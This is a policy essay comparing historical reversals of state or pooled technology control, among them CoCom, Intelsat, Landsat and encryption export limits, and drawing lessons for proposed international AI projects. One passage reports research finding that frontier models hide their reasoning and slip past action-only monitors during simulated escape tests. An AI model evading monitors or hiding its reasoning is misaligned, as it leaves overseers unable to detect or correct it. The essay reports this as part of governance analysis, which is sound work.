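# Why pooled or state control of technologies comes undone, and what that implies for AI

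## The cases, and what it means for control to unwind

Governments leave most technologies to the market and regulate them from outside. They have gone further with a few that they regard as strategic because military power or standing among other states depends on them. *State control* means that one government owns a technology, runs it, or decides who may have it. *Pooled control* means that several states do this jointly under an agreement. Satellites, nuclear fuel, encryption software and advanced electronics have all come under one or the other since 1945, usually with the United States in charge or in the lead.

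Much of that control has since ended or loosened. A *reversal* is the end or substantial loosening of pooled or state control, by sale, opening to rivals, repeal or lapse. A *driver* is a cause that pushes an arrangement towards a reversal. Six drivers seem plausible: the threat that justified control fades; the technology spreads to people outside the arrangement; a rival system starts to compete with it; governments want money; governing opinion turns against state ownership; or the people who run the arrangement stand to gain from owning what replaces it. This history is now of practical use because writers on artificial intelligence propose that states jointly develop the most capable systems or ration access to them, and take some of these arrangements as models. If a few drivers recur across the cases, a new arrangement will probably face them too, but AI planners have little to learn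 from the cases if the reversals happened for reasons peculiar to their time.

### What can end, and what can stay

Control has three parts that are easy to confuse, and each can end while the others continue. Public ownership means that a state or a body of states owns or runs the technology. Exclusivity means that nobody else may have it or compete with it. Public oversight means that some public authority can set conditions for whoever has it.

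Intelsat, a worldwide system of communications satellites jointly owned by its member states, lost its exclusivity decades before it was privatized. Its interim agreements of 1964 ruled out regional systems. The permanent agreements of 1973 kept the language of a single system but gave members a procedure for setting up separate ones, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought. Ownership stayed public until 2001. ITSO, a treaty organization with 149 member states, still holds the private successor to certain duties, such as global coverage and open access. That successor now belongs to the satellite company SES, which came under ITSO's oversight when it bought Intelsat in July 2025.

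ITSO is a *residual body*, a small public organization left after a reversal to watch over the successor's public duties. In *Crossing a Rubycon*, the space lawyer von der Dunk (2013) found that Intelsat, its maritime counterpart Inmarsat and the European system Eutelsat each left a residual body behind when they became companies. Each body had the full legal standing of an intergovernmental organization but a much smaller job. The companies also came under national licensing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to authorize and supervise what private operators do in space, so the United States licenses Intelsat under its communications law and the United Kingdom licenses Inmarsat under its space law. Privatization therefore shifted oversight to other bodies more than it eliminated it, although holding a company to its promises gives much less control than owning its satellites.

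A government can regain ownership of a technology while giving up exclusive control of it, as the United States did with Landsat, its programme for photographing the Earth's land surface from orbit. An act of 1992 ended nearly a decade of attempts to privatize Landsat and returned it to federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* (2014) explains that the same act let the government license private imaging satellites, whose operators could choose their own customers and prices. Similarly, a treaty body for AI could keep its datacenters long after competitors had ended its monopoly.

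### Eight cases

A sale is the plainest form of reversal. For decades the US government enriched uranium (raised the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for weapons and later for power reactors. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 transferred this work to a government-owned corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the government sold through a public stock offering in July 1998. The government and USEC kept doing business after the sale. *Department of Energy* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts 23 transactions between USEC and the Energy Department from the sale to mid-2015. USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013.

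When several states own a system together, no single government can sell it, and members have instead converted the organization into a company and a residual body. Governments adopted Inmarsat's convention in 1976 to give ships a satellite link for distress calls and ordinary traffic, and the system began operating in 1982. In 1999 they split it this way, with IMSO as the residual body, and by the end of 2003 its former assets were entirely privately owned. Intelsat's members made a similar split in 2001.

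Landsat's privatisation failed, and it is the only one of the eight cases in which a government took the technology back. NASA launched the first satellite in July 1972. Congress passed a law in 1984 to move the programme into private hands, and the government chose a company, EOSAT, to run it with a promised subsidy of $250 million. The market for the pictures stayed small, the administration withheld part of the subsidy, and Congress returned the programme to government control in 1992.

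Export controls are legal limits on sending a technology, or knowledge of it, abroad. They involve no public property that could be sold, so they end when they lapse or governments relax them. Western states and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree what to keep from the Soviet bloc. It dated from 1949, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The members kept applying its lists nationally until a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia.

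American limits on exporting encryption, the software and hardware that scramble messages, developed during the Cold War and ended largely through regulation. In *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), effective 14 January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration let companies sell encryption of any key length (longer keys are harder to break) to individuals, firms and other non-government buyers almost everywhere. The bureau still required a technical review before sale, some reporting afterwards and a licence for many sales to foreign governments, and it kept the existing embargoes on seven countries.

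The Global Positioning System, the American military's satellite navigation network, reached the public with a signal made deliberately less accurate by a feature called Selective Availability. The government gave up this control in two steps, without transferring any property. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ordered the feature turned off at midnight on 1 May 2000, which made civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. In September 2007 the government chose to buy its next satellites without the feature, which made the policy permanent, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

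The oldest case is the US government's nuclear monopoly, which had a domestic and an international part. At home, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept fissile material and the plants that made it in federal hands, until a new act in 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence. Abroad, the United States was the only country with the bomb. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that some American policymakers expected this to last indefinitely, and that the Soviet test of 1949 proved them wrong. The test is an example of *diffusion*, the spread of the ability to make or use a technology to actors outside the arrangement. It does not count as a reversal, because the United States did not choose it. The reversal came when the United States decided to share nuclear technology, through Atoms for Peace in 1953 and the 1954 act.

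| Case | Control began | Main reversal | Public ownership | Exclusivity | Public oversight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 1964 | 2001 | Ended 2001 | Loosened from 1973 | Residual body; US licensing |
| Inmarsat | 1979 (treaty in force) | 1999 | Ended 1999–2003 | Iridium now also carries the ships' distress service | Residual body; UK licensing |
| Landsat | 1972 | 1984, undone in 1992 | A company ran it, then federal agencies again | Private rivals allowed from 1984, on freer terms from 1992 | Commerce Department licences |
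| USEC | 1940s as a federal programme; 1993 as a corporation | 1998 | Ended 1998 | Only firm able to fuel US tritium production until 2013 | Federal oversight committee |
| CoCom | 1949 | 1994 | None to end | Joint embargo on the East ended | National lists, then Wassenaar |
| Encryption export limits | Cold War | 2000 | None to end | Ended for most buyers | Reviews, reports, some licences |
| Blurring of civilian GPS | Part of the system's design | 2000 | Unchanged | The military lost its advantage in accuracy | Government can still deny signals region by region |
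| US nuclear monopoly | 1946 | 1953–54 | Ended for power reactors | Broken abroad in 1949, loosened at home in 1954 | Reactor licences; international agency from 1957 |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so it would be misleading to call any of these technologies "deregulated". For USEC, the new oversight even came first. An executive order of May 1998, reproduced in the U.S. Code, set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee two months before the stock offering in which the company was sold.

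### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Six of the eight main reversals happened between 1994 and 2001. In those years the Cold War was over, fibre-optic cables and the internet were spreading, governments were cutting deficits and privatization was popular, so the timing is consistent with almost any explanation. This makes the two cases outside that period, the nuclear monopoly and Landsat, more important as evidence than two cases out of eight would normally be.

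A factor counts as a cause only if it came before the decision to unwind control, the people who made that decision acted on it, and arrangements without it lasted.

The test of timing narrows the possible motives for ending the blurring of GPS. Clinton had committed the government in March 1996 to ending the practice within ten years, with a yearly review from 2000 onwards. When he switched it off in 2000, people on the internet suggested hidden motives, and Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected some of them. They said he wanted to undercut the Europeans, who were planning their own navigation system, to divide officials then meeting at a radio conference in Istanbul, or to help Vice President Gore's presidential campaign. Because the commitment dates from 1996, the Istanbul meeting and the 2000 campaign can explain the date at most. The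 European plans had a longer history, so the test does not rule them out. Similarly, the proposal to privatize Landsat predates the presidency of Ronald Reagan, the president most associated with privatization, since the Carter administration recommended an eventual transfer to the private sector in 1979.

It is harder to establish whether the people who made the decision acted on a driver, because official statements justify decisions as well as explain them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the sale of USEC, the explanation given was that Congress had come to see that the government "had no business controlling an enterprise" with only private customers. That is good evidence of how people in Congress wanted to explain the sale, but weaker evidence of why it happened. What officials wrote or paid for before the outcome is better evidence. Clinton's statement cites threat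 assessments, but it also mentions that the military had already demonstrated a way to deny GPS signals in a chosen region. That demonstration is informative because armed forces seldom develop a substitute for something they intend to keep.

Comparing these cases with arrangements that lasted also helps rule out causes that were present in both. In March 1983 the Reagan administration proposed transferring both Landsat and the government's weather satellites to private owners. Congress forbade the sale of the weather satellites but accepted the plan for Landsat. Since the same administration proposed both transfers, its belief in privatization cannot by itself explain the different outcomes.

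Statistical analysis of a larger sample would only partly make up for having so few cases. The political scientist Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who has studied the deaths of intergovernmental organizations since 1815, found that they correlate with geopolitical shocks and with small membership. She argues that such correlations do not show what causes an organization to end until someone traces how those factors worked in particular cases. The eight cases here, however, were chosen because control loosened, so they cannot show how often that happens.

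A real cause may still have mattered less than its advocates think. A *trigger* sets off the decision at a particular moment; without it, the decision would have come later or not at all. An *enabling condition* makes the decision possible or less of a sacrifice, and may be in place for years before anyone uses it. Other factors only shape the form of the exit. In the GPS case, the ability to deny signals by region was an enabling condition, because it meant the military gave up little, and the yearly review due to start in 2000 looks like the trigger. The sale of USEC shows how a factor can shape an exit. According to GAO, the president told the corporation in July 1997 to explore a sale to a single buyer and a public stock offering side by side. The government had already decided to give up the company, so whatever tipped the choice between them determined only who would own it. The distinction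 matters most for claims of *capture*, the steering of a public body's decisions towards the private gain of those it oversees or those who run it, because insiders may bend the terms of a sale that would have happened without them.

### Three arrangements for AI

The AI proposals differ in what they would control, and the drivers are unlikely to affect them all equally. The proposals mostly concern *frontier models*, AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and *compute*, the computing power used to train or run a model.

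The most ambitious option is a joint project of states. The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted one in unusual detail, called "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Private companies would develop the AGI under contract.

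Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the project approves and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries that stay outside but respect the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and the right to trade in AI products. Those that refuse would be shut out of AI-related trade. Permanent terms must replace these within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also started with temporary terms, and its permanent agreements cut the American share of the votes from a guaranteed majority to at most 40%.

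This plan has all three parts of control. The project owns the models, its training limit makes it exclusive, and its governing board oversees it. The plan also has a way out. The draft reserves major decisions for a two-thirds vote, including whether to pass the intellectual property, and the right to commercialize it, to a private company. Members could thus privatize the project without amending the treaty. MacAskill, who thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong, would not necessarily count that as failure, because he asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", long enough to slow down at dangerous moments. Control under a plan of this kind has to outlast the danger, but it doesn't have to be permanent.

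The main alternatives he considers include a project run by the US government alone and private development under regulation. Both are forms of national control, but a government project involves public ownership, while a licensing system relies on oversight alone. Under licensing, companies keep their models but need permission before they train or release one. In the nuclear case, control moved from something like a government project to something like licensing between 1946 and 1954. Licensing is particularly difficult for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a regulator can refuse permission to publish a model but cannot recall the copies once it is published.

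The remaining arrangement is a coalition that restricts chips. Its members would withhold the specialized processors used for training, and the machines that make them, from countries they distrust. They would own no models and might license none. CoCom is the obvious precedent. The United States already uses export controls on this hardware, as Vermeer notes, and a coalition would need the cooperation of the supply-chain countries in MacAskill's list. Vermeer argues that physical assets are far easier to govern than nonphysical ones, and he advises caution about governing AI the way encryption was once governed. By that reasoning, a chip is more like enriched uranium, while a trained model, which is a file, is more like encryption software. A coalition could therefore keep control of the chips for some time after losing control of the models trained on them.

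## When the threat that justified control fades

When states withhold a technology, their companies lose sales, their officials spend months on licences, and their researchers have to keep secrets. Governments put up with this because they fear what an enemy would do with the technology. When the enemy weakens, or only seems to, governments see less reason for the controls, but their companies still lose as many sales. The states that lose most ask for exceptions, then read the rules loosely or ignore them. Others see competitors take orders they had refused, and start doing the same. Eventually the states dissolve the arrangement or replace it with a less strict one. Because each state acts on its own view of the danger, control can weaken even while the state leading the arrangement is as alarmed as ever.

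CoCom, the Western committee that kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, went through all of this over more than forty years, with long interruptions.

### How CoCom worked

According to Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, President Truman sent his commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, to Europe to persuade the allies to deny advanced technology to the Soviet Union. This led to the creation of CoCom. Soon afterwards NATO, which could not match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers, decided to rely on better weapons instead. Denying technology became part of the alliance's defence, because better weapons would give NATO little advantage if the Soviet bloc could buy the parts for its own.

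The committee rested on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, because some governments did not want to advertise that they discriminated against the East (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). It met weekly in a basement room in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, with a staff of about 20. It kept three lists: one for nuclear items, one for munitions and an industrial list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Lipson 1999, *The Reincarnation of COCOM*). Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, or to approve the sale of a listed item to a target country. The exporter's government had to notify the others of a proposed sale, and any of them could veto it. The members quarrelled most over the industrial list, which covered things their companies badly wanted to sell, such as computers and machine tools.

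CoCom could not punish a member that broke the rules. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that would not cooperate. But Mastanduno's earlier research, which Lipson follows, found that the Europeans never believed the threat, because Washington plainly cared more about their recovery than about tight controls. In his account, the Korean War did the most to get them to cooperate. If that is right, fear held CoCom together more than American pressure did.

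CoCom's later history fits this reading. During the détente of the 1970s, members, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they agreed to propose none for the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration put money and staff into the neglected Paris office. But the administration overreached after Poland declared martial law in 1981. It restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and applied the ban to foreign companies that used American parts, although its allies were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. Britain and France used national laws to stop their companies from complying. Wallerstein and Snyder think the episode made the other members suspicious of American motives for years. According to Labbé and van Ham, in *West European Approach Towards COCOM*, West Europeans also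 accused the United States of using CoCom to protect its own industry.

American companies had grievances too. A consultant to a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The panel's report seemed likely to bring a general loosening. Two months later, news broke that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol, and the government did not seriously consider loosening controls again while Reagan was president. By then CoCom had survived decades of quarrels among its member countries, even though they knew what the controls cost.

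### The end of the veto

In October 1989, two weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, the members agreed in Paris to keep trimming the lists. A British minister cited "international and industrial developments" as the background, according to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. The cuts soon became much deeper. In May 1990 the United States proposed dropping 30 of the industrial list's 120 categories. It also proposed easing restrictions on goods such as personal computers, which the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), noted were readily available throughout the world. In June, according to Hansard (1990), the members deleted 30 items and adopted a British plan to replace the whole industrial list with a short "core list".

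They agreed on the new system in May 1991. Fitzwater (1991) said that it halved the controls left after a one-third cut the previous June. Together the two rounds removed about two thirds of the controls before the Soviet Union broke up that December. The reasons he gave were a changing strategic situation and the rapid spread of some technologies. The remaining controls were meant to preserve the lead in weaponry that the West had just demonstrated in the Gulf War.

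West Germany had wanted to go further. According to a statement of its position printed by the National Academies, members could drop 70% to 90% of the industrial list. West Germany also objected to favourable treatment for Eastern Europe being decided case by case, because an American veto could reverse the policy at any time and companies would not invest on those terms. Other Europeans were more cautious. Many were eager to help Mikhail Gorbachev rebuild the Soviet economy, but said in another National Academies study that some controls on very advanced technology should stay.

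For a while the members tried to give CoCom a new purpose. After the Soviet break-up they set up a forum with the reforming countries and offered them looser controls if they would police their own exports, according to a summary of a British Foreign Office paper, *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023). Russia was not satisfied, and at a summit in Vancouver in April 1993 President Yeltsin told Clinton that CoCom was harming reform. Davis (1994), then the State Department's under secretary for security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World* that the United States and its allies had concluded that the arrangement "had outlived its strategic rationale and could not be sustained". Davis cited the Soviet collapse, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and the wish to help Russia's economy instead of holding it back. Because the West now wanted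 Russia to succeed, the controls did harm even when they worked.

Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. Lipson found that American officials traced the decision to the Vancouver summit, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld said that Germany had demanded CoCom's end. The question came up again at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000). The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, said he had always read that the United States took the lead. John Holum of the State Department replied that it had accepted the end of CoCom only when its partners would no longer follow the procedures. He admitted that he had not been at the centre of events, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the allies. But a correction later in the hearing supports his version. He and William Reinsch of the Commerce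 Department both said at first that the United States had not actively proposed a veto for CoCom's successor. Reinsch was then advised that it had done so repeatedly in 1993 and 1994, and that the others had refused. These repeated requests suggest that the United States was not eager to be rid of controls.

The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took more than two years to negotiate after CoCom closed. The United States wanted Russia to give up arms sales to Iran before joining, while the Europeans thought an arrangement without Russia would be useless. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke down over when a member must report an "undercut", a sale of something that another member has refused to sell. The members settled on reporting undercuts within 60 days of granting the licence. They keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides alone what to export, and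 the founding document names no target country.

Reinsch's testimony shows how much weaker this was. The United States had approved two sales of advanced five-axis machine tools to China in recent years, while its partners, which considered China a market, had approved more than 20. Japan approved a joint venture to make chips in China before Washington had finished debating whether to let American companies apply for a licence.

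### The Soviet collapse and the older quarrels

CoCom's lists shrank sharply only after communist governments began to fall in Eastern Europe, and its members decided to close it less than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. American licensing also fell. Davis said that the government reviewed about 120,000 dual-use licences a year in the mid-1980s and 27,000 in 1993, and expected to review 16,000 in 1994. The members' older quarrels cannot explain why CoCom ended when it did, because they were at their worst during the pipeline dispute of the early 1980s, and the members responded by modernizing CoCom. Foreign availability, meaning that buyers could get the same goods elsewhere, helped determine which items members dropped first. It is a poor explanation for why they abolished the committee, because they could have dropped widely available goods and kept a veto over the rest, as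 they did in 1991.

The fading threat was not enough by itself to end the controls, though. Lipson points out that NATO lost the same enemy and survived. He attributes the difference to concern about economic competitiveness, fear that controls were obstructing market reforms in the East, and resentment of American dominance. NATO membership did not require governments to block their companies' sales, which probably made the alliance easier to keep without an enemy.

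The Soviet collapse accounts for most of the decision to end CoCom, but decades of mistrust help explain why its members could not agree on a strong replacement. According to Reinsch, the Europeans refused a new veto partly because the military threat that justified the old one had gone, and partly because they expected Washington to use it to enforce its own sanctions on countries such as Iran and Cuba. They had seen it do something similar over the pipeline. The United States also had reason to hesitate, since Russia, as a member, could have used a veto to block American arms sales to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

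### The railways and radio after 1918

The effect of a fading threat on government control is easier to see when the threat is a war that ends on a known day. President Wilson ordered the US Navy to take over the country's radio stations in April 1917, as the United States entered the First World War. The Navy ran the commercial stations it needed and shut down the others, including amateur stations. That December Wilson also took over the railways, which could not cope with the war traffic. The law that settled the owners' compensation required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty's ratification.

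In both cases officials tried to keep their wartime control. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the government, asked Congress in December 1918 for five more years of control, and railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. In the same month the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked a House committee to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. He argued that radio had to be a monopoly because stations interfere with one another unless a single authority runs them. Amateurs and radio companies objected, and the committee shelved the bill in January 1919. Congress did not give McAdoo his extension either. The government returned the railways and the commercial radio stations at the beginning of March 1920, less than sixteen months after the armistice and before the United States had formally made peace with Germany.

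Daniels had a respectable argument, and interference did become a serious problem when broadcasting spread in the 1920s. But he was giving a new reason to keep a power that Congress had granted for the war, and the people who had lost their stations were waiting to get them back. The Navy then pursued a more limited aim. Its officers feared that the British-controlled Marconi company would dominate long-distance radio, so they discouraged General Electric from selling Marconi the rights to a powerful transmitter and supported the creation of an American company, RCA, in 1919. The fear of a foreign rival outlasted the war, but it led to a private company under American control instead of a Navy monopoly.

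### Controls without a threat, and threats without controls

Controls can outlast the threat that justified them, as American export controls did after 1945. Congress had given the president power over exports of military goods in 1940 as a temporary measure and had extended it several times. Wallerstein and Snyder show that after the war the government kept the restrictions mainly because materials were scarce. By the time that reason was weakening, the Soviet Union had become another. Congress still called the controls temporary in the 1949 law, which it renewed seven times by 1965. A later export control law expired in 2001, but presidents continued the controls under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

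The contrast with the railways and radio suggests that control outlasts its threat when officials have another justification for it and nobody is waiting to reclaim property. National controls are also easier to keep than pooled ones, because a government can maintain its own restrictions without any other state's consent. CoCom's lists could therefore outlast the committee, though the veto ended with it.

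Governments have also lifted controls while the danger remained. CoCom's sister committee for China limited trade more tightly than CoCom did for the Soviet bloc, a gap known as the China differential. From 1954 Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for looser limits, largely on behalf of their traders, according to an American government paper released by the CIA. In April 1957 more than 100 members of Parliament backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports, according to the *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)* to the State Department. Hansard (1957) records that the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced the next month that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. The United States kept its total embargo.

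The Korean War had ended in 1953, so the British may have felt safer, but Lloyd did not argue that China had become harmless. He said that Britain would keep cooperating with its allies for their common security. Commercial pressure was enough to remove the additional restrictions on China, but Britain kept those it thought the danger justified. This is consistent with events after 1989, when commercial pressure that had long existed began to achieve much more.

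Threats can also come back. The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted Russia when Russia looked like a future partner. Lind and Mastanduno report that, as relations worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control lists and gathered intelligence from the information members share. The United States has therefore built its recent controls on China outside Wassenaar, through its own rules and separate deals with allies.

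### Two dangers behind control of AI

Proposals to control AI are motivated by two dangers, which can grow or fade independently. The first is that a rival state will gain military or economic power from AI. The second is that an AI system, whichever country built it, might escape its developers' control or give small groups the means to do great harm. Support for a coalition that withholds chips from China depends mainly on the first danger. Support for a joint project like MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" depends on both, because its members would want to stay ahead of outsiders and to be able to slow down when development became dangerous.

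The threat from a rival can fade, as the Soviet threat did, and for many of the countries concerned it is already weaker. Lind and Mastanduno note that American officials see China as their main rival, but that the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from it, and that South Korea fears both Chinese retaliation and being drawn into a war. All three countries are among the proposed founders of MacAskill's project. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea. A coalition held together only by fear of China would therefore start with less shared fear than CoCom had and much more trade to lose.

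Such a coalition would weaken if tensions between Washington and Beijing eased, or if its joint project built AGI well before China could. In the second case, members that had joined to stay ahead of China would have less reason to accept limits on their own companies, just as the project began to operate its most powerful and least understood systems.

The danger from AI itself does not come from a government that could collapse or sign a treaty, but it can seem to fade when it has only become harder to observe. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.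 Fewer detected incidents would therefore be poor evidence that models had become safer. NATO faced a similar problem with the Soviet submarines that Toshiba's machines had helped to quiet, since detecting fewer of them did not mean that fewer were at sea.

Successful control could have the same effect on opinion. If a project prevented every serious accident, its members would feel the burden of the limits each year but see little sign of the accidents they had prevented.

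For now, there is concern about AI in both China and the United States. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In the United States, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

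Neither is strong evidence that governments would make sacrifices to control AI. An essay on global governance can also serve China's diplomacy, and people who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or schools rather than loss of control. Better evidence would be a government giving up something valuable, for example by delaying one of its own country's models at a real commercial cost. Still, a danger that both sides recognize could justify an arrangement that includes China, and that arrangement would keep its purpose if relations improved.

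It would be risky to found an arrangement on rivalry and expect to change its purpose later. CoCom's members tried this in the early 1990s. Iraq's weapons programmes had alarmed them all, and they agreed that Iran, Libya and North Korea were worrying too. But they could not agree on how much trade to give up in response, and they lost the veto in the change. The founders of an AI project who want binding limits on members' own development would do better to write them into its founding terms, while fear of a rival still makes members willing to accept them.

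It also matters when those terms expire. The wartime railway law tied the railways' return to a peace treaty, a rough sign that the emergency was over. The deadlines for permanent terms in MacAskill's draft don't depend on whether anyone has shown that the systems are safe, so members could be renegotiating the limits when the technology is most dangerous.

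## When the technology spreads beyond the controllers

A control can fail even while the technology remains as dangerous as ever, if people outside the control learn to make the technology themselves. The control loses its effect in stages. At first only the controlling states can make the product, so their refusal to sell keeps it from everyone else. Once a few outsiders can make something comparable, the rule still restricts the companies that obey it, but buyers they turn away can go elsewhere. The companies can then tell their government that they are losing sales for no gain in security, and officials have to show what the rule still achieves.

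Control may still achieve something after a technology spreads, because the outsiders' version may be worse or harder to use, and a delay of a few years can be valuable. The American government and American software companies spent most of the 1990s arguing over how far encryption had spread and whether slowing it further was worthwhile.

### Why the government limited encryption

Encryption relies on a secret number, the key. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys, and each additional binary digit, or bit, doubles the work. Until the 1970s such methods belonged almost entirely to governments and their armed forces. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace the end of this near-monopoly to two developments. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which came out of work at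 IBM and had a 56-bit key. Around the same time academics, including Diffie, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to control encryption research. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors send the agency their papers voluntarily. The government had more success controlling exports. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. The law on munitions made no allowance for whether a product was available from foreign suppliers, a test that had helped CoCom's members decide what to drop from their industrial list.

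The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing two versions of a product cost more than producing one, so companies often sold everyone the weaker version.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve products with keys of up to 40 bits. At the time, a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. According to Diffie and Landau, this was still a real concession, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and even weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have badly disrupted that sorting.

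The NSA therefore cared more about how many people used encryption than about whether a determined user could get it. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, made this point to Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He thought the agency would have been happy for only individuals and small companies to write encryption programs, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. By that standard, a few good foreign products did little harm. The danger was that large companies would build strong encryption into software that everyone used.

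### A key for the government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to give the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Under the plan, as described in *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), manufacturers would put a "Clipper chip" in telephones to scramble calls with a secret NSA method much stronger than DES. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. The key would be split between the Commerce and Treasury departments, which would release their halves to investigators with legal authority. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many devices that the market would follow.

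Only two of the 320 comments that the government received on the plan were favourable. The government adopted the scheme as a federal standard, but hardly anyone bought the devices. In 1994, after its adoption, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the part of the transmission that gave investigators access and still use the strong encryption.

Officials then let companies export 56-bit products for two years from the start of 1997 if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys, which private firms could hold instead of federal agencies. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on this, but the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. In September 1998 the administration announced that it would allow 56-bit exports without the condition. Two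 months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days, so the concession was worth much less than it would have been in 1992.

Key escrow was unusually vulnerable to the spread of alternatives. An ordinary export limit can still slow people down when alternatives exist, but escrow depends on people choosing a product they know the American government can get into. Few would choose it if they could buy a similar product without that access. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out in 1994 that sophisticated criminals were especially unlikely to choose escrowed products.

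### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the limits tried to show that such products existed. A software industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products in June 1993, against 133 American ones. A longer-running survey had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, George Washington University, 1999) updated that survey and counted 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the 805 used methods that allow longer keys than DES. The paper also identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

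The survey is good evidence that the knowledge had spread, but weaker evidence that American limits had stopped working. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition campaigning against the limits, paid for part of it. The researchers counted products, not sales, so a program with a dozen users weighed as much as one with a million. About a fifth of the products met their definition of strong. Some of the growth since 1997 came from finding products that the earlier survey may have missed. But the researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

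The government had made sure that such counts could not bind it. The export law for ordinary commercial goods required officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad. When Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in November 1996, his order set that requirement aside, stating that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed and that the facts were too secret for a court to review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) still described the controls as potentially "very effective", on the ground that few countries could make highly sophisticated products and most of those shared American concerns. The bureau had to make such a finding to justify the controls, so the report is poor evidence of what officials privately believed.

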